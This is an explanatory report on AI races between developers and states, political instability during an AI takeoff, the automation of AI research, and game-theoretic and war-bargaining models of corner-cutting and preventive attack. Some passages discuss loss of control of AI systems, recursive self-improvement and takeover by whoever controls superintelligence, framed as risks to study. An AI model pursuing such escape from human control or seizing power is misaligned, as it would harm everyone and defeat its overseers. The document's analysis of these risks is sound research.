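# AI races between developers and states, and political instability during an AI takeoff

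## What an AI race is, and what counts as political instability

An AI race is a contest between developers of artificial intelligence, or between the states behind them, in which being first or ahead brings a reward and precautions slow competitors down. A developer here means a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or China's DeepSeek. Researchers worry about these races because competitors who would all prefer to move carefully may all move fast, each fearing that caution would give a rival the lead. Political instability means disruption of who governs a country, or of their ability to govern it. Very rapid AI progress could coincide with political upheaval or cause it, and upheaval could in turn raise or lower the pressure to hurry.

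### The three parts of a race

For a contest to be a race in this sense, being ahead must be worth something. Precautions must also take time, money or computing power that a competitor could otherwise spend on getting ahead. And an accident must be able to harm everyone, including careful competitors and people who took no part.

Ordinary competition often lacks one of these features. Airlines compete for passengers, but an airline that skimps on maintenance and has a crash bears much of the damage itself through lawsuits and lost ticket sales, so it has a commercial reason to keep its planes safe. Rivalry among AI developers can be ordinary too. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a scorecard that both companies cite, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That change in ranking is evidence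 that the companies are rivals, but not that any developer skipped a test.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a contest with all three features. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI) and perhaps, soon afterwards, superintelligence. AGI would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would be far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. They say that building such systems is faster and easier without regard for safety. A race would shorten the time for work on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend) and draw money and researchers away from it. The harm they fear most is that humans lose control of the AI, which would harm the winner as well as the losers. Since competitors disagree about what is safe, the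 least cautious of them may determine the outcome for the rest.

The claim that safety slows development fits some precautions better than others. Work that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, whereas a month of testing before release delays the release by a month. A competitor's temptation to lower its safety level, the share of possible precautions it takes, should also depend on the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to win than to see a rival win safely. A competitor has little reason to risk lowering its safety level if a rival's safe victory would be nearly as good as its own. But if officials think a rival's victory would mean subjugation, they might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. Rendall and colleagues illustrate this danger with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

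Reckless deployment means training, using or releasing a system at a risk the developer would not accept without rivals. The definition depends on what the developer would have done without rivals, which nobody can observe. A company that releases a dangerous model because it believes the model is harmless has made a mistake, but competition did not necessarily cause it.

### Developers against developers, states against states

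AI companies can race each other while states do the same. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. It describes each company, and each country, as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, know the pressure inside their companies first-hand, but they are informed outsiders on the motives of states.

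It is less clear whether the states are racing. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that the US government has let Nvidia ship its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it were set on winning a race. But public conduct is weak evidence of what a state is doing in secret, and a state could start a race because it believes the other side is already racing.

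Chips are the most physical link between the two levels. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China. The US government also decides which chips American firms may sell to Chinese developers, so a diplomatic decision can speed up or slow down a company. Money is another link. Investors have reason to favour developers that seem likely to win, and governments court such investment. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to the German investor page *Anthropic Aktie*. In 2025 President Donald Trump joined OpenAI and its partners in announcing Stargate, a plan to put $500 billion into American AI infrastructure by 2029.

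The contest between states affects AI companies through regulation and military contracts. Critics of AI rules, including the Trump administration, have cited the risk of losing ground to competitors. OpenAI dropped a blanket ban on military uses of its models in January 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, found in 2021 that most of the Chinese military's suppliers of AI equipment were private technology companies founded after 2010.

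Foreign competitors can catch up with a leading company through theft or through unauthorized distillation, in which they train their own model on the answers of a better one. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could make any lead short-lived. That would make winning less valuable, but it would also deprive the leader of extra months it might have spent on safety.

Competition between developers can also be easier or harder to restrain than competition between states. A government that merged its developers into one national project would end the race among them but might intensify the race with other countries. An enforceable agreement between two governments could restrain companies that would never have trusted each other.

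### Takeoff, and what it does to a race

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster, mainly because AI does AI research. Better models write code and run experiments, so the next models arrive sooner and do even more of the work. Writers often call a steep takeoff an intelligence explosion. When an AI system can design its own successor without human help, they call this recursive self-improvement.

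In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They write that total research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once there is about as much AI labour as human labour, AI's growth rate largely determines how fast the total grows. The argument is weaker on how quickly more research effort would lead to finished technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, which has to wait for slow experiments, and sceptics point out that new ideas must still pass through procurement and production.

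Even a milder acceleration would turn the same lead in months into a larger lead in capability. Let C(t) be the leader's capability at time t, and suppose that the laggard follows the same path L months later. The gap between them is C(t) − C(t − L), or roughly the pace of progress multiplied by L. If the pace doubles for both, the laggard is still L months behind, but the gap in capability doubles. A developer that spends two months on a safety test also forgoes more progress at the faster pace. If only the leader accelerates, its lead grows in months as well.

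The most extreme kind of lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear deterrent by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a leak-proof missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, however, expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. No one can test either view yet. But whether competitors believe such an advantage is possible may matter nearly as much to a race as whether it is, because fear of a rival gaining it could lead otherwise responsible competitors to cut corners.

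Takeoff also leaves less time to test, bargain or legislate. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of the past century running ten times faster. In that version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. People and institutions do not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even during the Covid-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator had to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Their thought experiment shows why a parliament that copes with today's pace might not cope with ten times that pace, though it is not evidence that such an acceleration will come.

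### How far the automation of AI research has gone

Most figures on AI's role in AI development come from the developers. Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company also says that the working hours of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, passed those of its human staff in March 2026. But according to the same self-reported data, summarized in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to company safety documentation quoted by the commentator Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

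The best outside evidence covers a single company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's overall best guess is that the pace has doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the contributions simply add together, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

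Outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions with a racing argument, saying that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The speed-up is also clear only when the series includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and the rate otherwise stayed the same.

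Staff impressions are even weaker evidence. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far above the doubling in measured progress. METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, because of the survey's small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

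Human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low. If METR's estimate is right, AI is now the main cause of faster progress at one leading developer. Whether a doubling counts as "much faster", and so as the start of a takeoff, is a question of degree. METR's study doesn't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals or the whole field is speeding up.

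### Five kinds of political instability

Different kinds of political disruption would affect AI developers in different ways. The most familiar kind is abrupt policy reversal after a change of government. It is lawful and leaves the constitution intact, but it can remove rules and the people who apply them within weeks. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the Trump administration's new Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, a group that included most of the government's AI staff.

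Conflict between government and developers counts as instability when it puts the state's ability to govern in question. This would happen if a government seized a company's data centres, or if a company defied a lawful order to shut a model down. Trump's rejection of Amodei's 2026 call for a slowdown was a policy dispute, so it doesn't count. Mass unrest, such as strikes or riots over lost jobs, counts if it hampers the work of government, but a peaceful march does not.

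Irregular seizure of power includes coups, as well as elected leaders cancelling elections or ignoring the courts. AI may add a new way to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the dangers of an intelligence explosion, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on the technology could empower dictators at home. The remaining kind of instability is international crisis, a confrontation that carries a real risk of war, for example over Taiwan. It counts as instability because it can absorb a government's attention, lead to emergency powers and interrupt the supply of chips.

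Strategic instability, unlike political instability within a country, is a relationship between states in which each has reason to strike first or escalate quickly, because it fears losing its deterrent or expects to be weaker later. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in October 1962, though neither government faced a coup or an uprising. A country can also have months of riots without any rival becoming more ready to attack it. Strategic instability is also distinct from an international crisis, which is an event that such instability makes more likely and harder to contain.

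### The causal questions

Official speeches cannot show whether racing shapes policy or governments invoke the race to justify what they already wanted, since the speeches would sound the same in both cases. Showing that racing causes reckless deployment requires some evidence that a developer would have been more careful without rivals, such as a safety rule it dropped when a competitor moved ahead.

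Racing might cause political instability if competition leads developers to release systems that displace workers faster than governments can respond. But rapid AI progress could produce both the racing and the unrest, so finding them together is little proof that one causes the other. Instability could also speed up a race or slow it down. A new government may abolish a safety rule, which would remove a constraint on developers, or cancel a subsidy they rely on. A crisis over Taiwan could alarm a state into trying to move faster while cutting off the chips it would need to do so.

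## Formal models: when competition makes developers cut safety

Game theory is one way to compare what a developer would do with and without rivals. A modeller writes down what each competitor wants, knows and can do, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. If competitors take fewer precautions in equilibrium than a lone developer would, the difference comes from competition, because nothing else in the model has changed. Such models are useful for showing which conditions make competitors more cautious or more reckless, and which of those results depend on a doubtful assumption. They cannot show how likely a real disaster is, because almost nothing in them comes from data on real developers.

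### A race decided by capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later researchers usually start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner finishes its AI, which works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level.

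A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity in this model is therefore the same as the winner's advantage.

Suppose that every team knows every capability and that the leader is ahead of the next team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − D. Winning is then worth almost s − D to the laggard, because that is the chance that its AI would work. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore gains by undercutting the leader when s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can prevent this by lowering its safety to D/e, and it has no reason to go lower. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses s = min(1, D/e).

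With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.8, the laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.5. Winning that way would be worth about 0.5 to the laggard, compared with 0.4 for staying behind. When the leader chooses 0.6, both options are worth 0.3, so the laggard gains nothing by cutting safety to win. A leader without rivals would choose full safety, so competition causes the entire 40% risk, even though the laggard never wins.

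The average disaster risk depends on how far ahead the leader tends to be. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of n teams leads the second-best by 1/(n + 1) on average. At e = 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so the average risk is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five. At e = 0.5 with two teams, the leader is far enough ahead to choose full safety in a quarter of races, and the average risk falls to about 0.42. The general formula in the paper gives the same three figures.

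### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They found that the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know no capabilities. The table shows the risk calculated from their formulas. In the last row, capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so skill matters more relative to corner-cutting.

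| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, capabilities up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to weigh a cut in safety against its average prospects. The cut slightly raises its chance of winning but adds risk in every race it would have won anyway. Teams that know only their own capability can choose to cut safety when they are weak. When all teams know each other's capabilities, two closely matched teams can see that a small cut in safety by the one behind would put it ahead.

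The kind of knowledge that does more damage varies from race to race. In the last row, learning the rival's capability raises the risk from 33% to 42%. In the row above, the same knowledge lowers it from 56% to 42%, because teams with less enmity have less to gain from undercutting a clear leader. So the finding does not mean that developers should always hide their progress from one another. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

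One suggestion is to merge teams and start joint projects, which would reduce both the number of rivals and the enmity between them. Another way to reduce enmity is a windfall clause, a pledge by developers to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this pledge to the model. If two bitter rivals (e = 1) each promise half the prize, and each values a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar it keeps, their effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the risk drops from 67% to about 49%. However, the winner might by then be powerful enough to break its promise.

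### Races with many rounds

Real developers make more than one decision, and they earn money before anyone reaches superintelligence. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, and in each round a player acts safely or unsafely. Players who act safely pay a cost and move at speed 1, while those who act unsafely pay nothing and move at a higher speed, v. The faster player takes a larger share of each round's income, and whoever completes all the rounds first wins a large prize.

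Unsafe players risk being found out and losing that round's income. They also risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The probability of a setback is p for a player who is always unsafe and p/2 for one who is unsafe half the time. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safely and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. Han and colleagues assume that players tend to imitate whoever is doing well, rather than calculate the best strategy, and work out which behaviour spreads.

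When the prize is close and far larger than the income from each round, one threshold determines whether both players are better off safe, and another determines whether safe play spreads. Two safe players share the prize. Two unsafe players also share it and get it v times sooner, but each loses its share with probability p. Both are better off safe if v(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe player can take the whole prize from a safe one, which makes unsafe play more attractive to imitate. Safe play therefore spreads only if p exceeds a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3v).

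If skipping precautions makes a player 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, players come to take precautions without any regulation. Between the two, they would be better off if everyone took precautions, but they drift toward skipping them, so a rule could help. Below 33%, they do better on average if everyone skips precautions. Adding more players widens the middle zone, because a single player who skips precautions can beat a group of players who take them.

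The chance that unsafe play will be detected matters little when a huge prize is near, but a great deal when the prize is far off and players depend on their income from each round. In the paper's main example, each round brings an income of 4 and safety costs 1. If unsafe play is never detected, safe play spreads only when the chance of a setback is above about 64%. If unsafe play has a 50% chance of being detected in each round, safe play spreads whatever the chance of a setback.

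Han and colleagues go further and argue that in such long races, monitoring can suppress risk-taking that would be good for society. That conclusion does not carry over to catastrophic risks, because the model defines society's welfare as the players' average payoff, which leaves out harm to bystanders. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which the racers share the harm from a setback. This left the results for short races unchanged but made individual players in long races more willing to take risks.

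Imitation is also a strange basis for predicting what a handful of developers would do in a race that happens once. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that this approach leaves out strategic choice and assumes that a kind of natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. The results also depend on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same game on networks in which a few players have many rivals and most have few. Unsafe play became much less common on these networks but hardly changed on a regular grid. If real industries resemble the uneven networks, a regulator might influence everyone by concentrating on the firms with the most rivals.

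### When a laggard catches up

In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead always makes the leader safer. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a larger lead can make the leader less safe when states can wait for a technology to become safer. In their model, two states gain knowledge at random, moving through three levels. At any time a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both sides. A state at the third level can win without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

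A laggard at the first level has no careful option, because the only version it can build is at the limit of its knowledge. Whether it deploys that version depends on how much it minds losing and on how well the crude technology works:

- If enmity is very low, both states wait for the third level and the risk is zero.
- If enmity is moderate, or the crude technology is unlikely to succeed, the laggard waits. Should it catch up, both states begin deploying careful versions, so a close race is riskier than an uneven one.
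- If enmity is high and the crude technology works fairly well, the laggard gambles. Catching up would let it get the same performance more safely, so a close race is less risky than an uneven one.

The risk is zero only if both states wait, but even a small chance of winning at once can be enough to make a state deploy. If two tied states both wait, each wins half the time, so each expects to lose e/2. Let q be the chance that deploying the careful version wins the race at once, and d the chance that it causes a disaster. Deploying reduces a state's expected loss from rivalry by qe/2 but adds an expected loss of d from disaster, so waiting is better only if qe is no more than 2d. With a disaster risk of 1% and enmity of 0.5, a state will deploy a technology that has more than a 4% chance of winning the race at once.

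If a capable laggard is desperate, the leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster that would harm both states. This motive disappears if accidents harm only the state responsible, although Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold in that case. A very weak laggard poses less danger because its chance of winning is too small to justify a gamble. Danger is therefore greatest when the laggard is too far behind to win safely but could still win by cutting safety.

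### When safer technology makes a race riskier

Safer technology may lead states to take more risks, just as better brakes may lead drivers to go faster. In one example with low enmity (e = 0.3), Stafford and colleagues vary the risk that a state causes a disaster each time it deploys the most powerful version of the technology it can build. Both states deploy at once when that risk is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both hold back, and if the laggard catches up, they use only a careful version.

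With the same settings, if each use of the most powerful version carries a 22% risk, the race in the model ends in disaster about 4% of the time, provided the states settle on the safest available equilibrium. If researchers cut the risk of each use to 16%, the race ends in disaster about 17% of the time. Disaster becomes about four times as likely because the states now use the most powerful version, which they avoided when it was riskier.

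Once states are already deploying the powerful version, further safety improvements do reduce the overall risk. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. The result applies when fear of an accident restrains a state and the improvement is too small to make up for losing that restraint, so it is not a general argument against safety research. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until the gain is large.

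### Sharing technology to end a race

A leader can also try to persuade a laggard to stop racing. Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which the laggard gives up its research. In return, the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so its lead stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. Stafford and Trager compare the bargain with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to states that renounce nuclear weapons.

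A leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to stop racing by sharing technology when offering money would fail. A laggard that takes the money and stops its research falls further behind, until it is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

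In one example, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader has too little to fear. If losing the race does less harm, the deal in this example fails whatever the size of the lead, because the leader no longer cares enough about the threat. Higher stakes can therefore help two rivals reach an agreement, even though they make precautions less attractive in most models.

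Information also plays a different role here than in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. States can punish cheating only if they notice it, so knowing what a rival is doing can make both sides safer. But Stafford and Trager found that some deals still hold even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research, for instance when the final breakthrough is far away or accidents would do great harm.

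Sharing is easier in the model than it would probably be in practice. The laggard faces no accident risk from the technology it receives, and that technology doesn't help it reach the final breakthrough unless it resumes research. In practice, a shared AI coding system might speed up the research that the laggard had promised to stop.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a pause is impossible often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would be better off if neither did. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. In their view, racing is so dangerous that a state would rather hold back together with its rival than race ahead alone, so it races only if it expects its rival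 to race. A trust dilemma has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, and either description can be correct in its model. The model has four variables. The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead. The winner's advantage, W, plays the same role as enmity in the earlier models. The cost of losing control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. Technological uncertainty determines how closely the result follows the lead. Each state either pauses, which is safe, or races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses, but if the racing state wins, there is a fixed 15% risk of catastrophe.

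The table shows what a state can expect when the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes all (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). A safe win is worth 1.

| What the state and its rival do | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The state races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| The state pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

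If losing control is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If losing control is three times as bad (C = 3), a state does best by matching its rival, whether the rival pauses or races, so the game is a trust dilemma. The game changes from the first type to the second when C is about 1.6. When C is above about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced.

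The outcome can change when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Both race if the harm from losing control is below about 1.35, only the laggard races between 1.35 and about 3.6, and both pause above 3.6. In the middle range, the leader is likely to win anyway and does not want to add a risk of catastrophe, while the laggard sees cutting safety as its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call the model's four outcomes Preemption (both race), Trust (a coordination problem with two equilibria), Subversion (only the laggard races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). With these settings, the coordination problem arises only when the states are fairly close.

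Reducing the winner's advantage or increasing uncertainty makes pausing more attractive. For evenly matched states, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 moves the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8, and doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect. Roussel and colleagues interpret uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but somebody always wins in their equations, so the variable measures how much luck affects who wins.

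The fixed 15% risk is the weakest part of the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, but those answers do not measure how much danger racing adds. A fixed figure also rules out the race to the bottom that worried Armstrong and colleagues, since two closely matched states racing each other run the same 15% risk as one racing alone. When both states pause, one still wins and collects the prize, so the model's "pause" is closer to careful development than to a true halt. This makes pausing look better than it would if a moratorium kept the benefits of superintelligence from everyone. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence.

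Under this model, Katzke and Futerman need to show that both governments fear the race enough to create a trust dilemma. Showing that superintelligence is dangerous is not enough, because governments act on what they believe. If one government in the evenly matched example puts the harm from losing control at 1 and the other puts it at 3, the first will race whatever the other does, so the second does best by racing too. Even in a trust dilemma, each government must be confident that the other shares its fear before they can escape the race, and game theory can't settle whether these conditions hold.

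### How much depends on the assumptions

Most of these results depend on the race having a single finish line. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that loses might still build its own superintelligence. If it did so at the same 15% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise to about 28%. The leader's caution would then offer less protection, because a reckless laggard could still cause a disaster later. But the winner's advantage is smaller if second place is valuable. AI companies today sell one model after another and repeatedly overtake each other, which looks more like the long races of Han and colleagues than a race for one prize. A steep takeoff would make a single finish line more plausible, since a lead of a few months could become decisive.

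A race might also end because the trailing competitor gives up. Stafford and colleagues did not model this case, but they expect that corner-cutting would be worst around the point where the race stops being close, because a little extra effort matters most there.

The assumption that every precaution slows a team down matters just as much. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability one for one, so a team can always go faster by taking fewer precautions. Suppose instead that the first 40% of precautions don't slow a team down, because they also improve the product. A trailing team then gains nothing by going below a safety level of 0.4. A team leading by 0.2 can choose a safety level of 0.6, because a trailing team at 0.4 could only draw level with it. In the original model, with enmity of 1, the same leader would choose 0.2.

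A legal minimum of 0.4 would have the same effect if both teams obeyed it. The leader's safety would exceed the minimum by the full amount of its lead, because the laggard could not go below 0.4. This gives some support to safety rules that cover every competitor, but only if laggards cannot evade them or move somewhere they don't apply.

The models also treat each company or state as a single rational decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that a ruling party facing an election may care more about the next few years than about the country's long-term interest, and that a change of government could alter a state's estimate of every variable. None of these models allows a laggard to attack or sabotage the leader. Experiments are needed to test whether people would play such games as the equations predict.

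The table below sets out the effect of each condition when the others stay the same.

| Condition | Usual effect | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Larger lead | The leader takes more precautions (Armstrong and colleagues) | A capable laggard in a bitter rivalry may gamble when it falls behind (Stafford and colleagues) or race while the leader pauses (Roussel and colleagues) |
| More rivals | Fewer precautions (Armstrong and colleagues; Han and colleagues) | Extra teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than corner-cutting (Armstrong and colleagues) |
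| Greater winner's advantage | Fewer precautions (Armstrong and colleagues; Stafford and colleagues; Roussel and colleagues) | High stakes can make a technology-sharing deal possible (Stafford and Trager) |
| More information about capabilities | Fewer precautions than when teams know nothing (Armstrong and colleagues) | Learning rivals' capabilities can help when enmity is low; seeing what rivals do helps states enforce a deal (Stafford and Trager) |
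| Racers share the harm instead of the culprit bearing it alone | More risk-taking in long races (Han and colleagues) | Little change when a large prize is near; shared harm can also lead the leader to deploy early, before the laggard causes a disaster (Stafford and colleagues) |
| Higher cost of losing control | More willingness to pause (Roussel and colleagues) | Both states may still race if one of them underestimates the cost |
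| Greater chance of being found out | More precautions in long races (Han and colleagues) | Little effect when a large prize is near |
| Safer technology | Bolder use, which can outweigh the gain in safety (Stafford and colleagues) | Lowers the risk if states would deploy the technology anyway |

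## Theory of conflict: fast power shifts and preventive attack

A state that is losing an AI race could also launch a preventive attack on the leader, using force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Theories of war help explain when such an attack would be rational for a government and whether a takeoff would create those conditions. They cannot show how likely an attack is, because no government has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence.

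### Why states fight when both lose by it

War is so destructive that two states could almost always do better by settling. Suppose they dispute a prize worth 1, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.2 to war damage whether it won or lost. Fighting is worth 0.3 to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 0.3. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on such a split.

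Sometimes the states disagree about who would win. If each state in the example believes it has a 75% chance of victory, each will insist on at least 0.55 of the prize, and no split can satisfy both. It is hard for them to resolve the disagreement by sharing information, because each gains by exaggerating its strength, and a state that reveals a secret weapon gives its rival time to prepare for it.

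The stakes may also be impossible to divide. Fearon thought this was rarely the real obstacle to agreement, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. AI might produce harder cases. A government that wants nobody to build superintelligence cannot easily compromise with one determined to build it, though they could still bargain over when and how to build it.

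The commitment problem is the explanation for conflict that matters most for AI. A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is stronger, nobody can hold it to that promise. A declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight while it still has a fair chance of winning.

### When a shift in power makes war rational

Fearon turned this reasoning into a formula. Suppose the prize yields 1 in every period, where a period is the time two governments need to strike or revise a bargain. The rising state would win a war now with probability p1 and a war in the next period with probability p2. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c per period. The declining state gives all later periods together a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, and the current period a weight of 1 − δ.

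If the declining state fights now, it can expect 1 − p1 − c per period. If it waits, the rising state can at best offer it the whole prize for the current period. After that, the rising state needs to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting later, which is 1 − p2 − c. Waiting is therefore worth (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p2 − c), and fighting now is better if

δ·p2 − p1 > (1 − δ)c.

The equivalent version in Fearon's article has (1 − δ)² on the right-hand side because he counts the whole cost of war at once instead of spreading it over time.

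With p1 = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, peace fails once the rival's chance of winning rises by about eight percentage points, to p2 = 0.58, even though war would consume two-fifths of what the declining state could expect to gain from it. Both states may know all these numbers and still fight, because a rapid shift in power can prevent a bargain even when neither side has secrets, as Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in 2006.

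The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. In the same example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 in a single period leads to war. If the same rise is spread evenly over four periods, the rising state can offset each step with concessions, and peace holds.

At the extreme, the rising state gains a decisive strategic advantage and is certain to win any later war. The declining state would then get the whole prize for one period and nothing afterwards, so waiting is worth only 0.1. Fighting now is worth 0.5 − c, which is more than 0.1 if c is below 0.4. The prospect of a sufficiently destructive war can therefore keep the peace even if power is about to shift completely, which is why nuclear weapons matter so much to this subject. Conversely, a less destructive way of stopping a rival, such as a cyberattack, makes preventive action more tempting.

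The formula takes the shift in power as given, but states can also bargain over the shift. For example, the technology-sharing deal that Stafford and Trager modelled would keep the leader's advantage constant.

### What a takeoff would change

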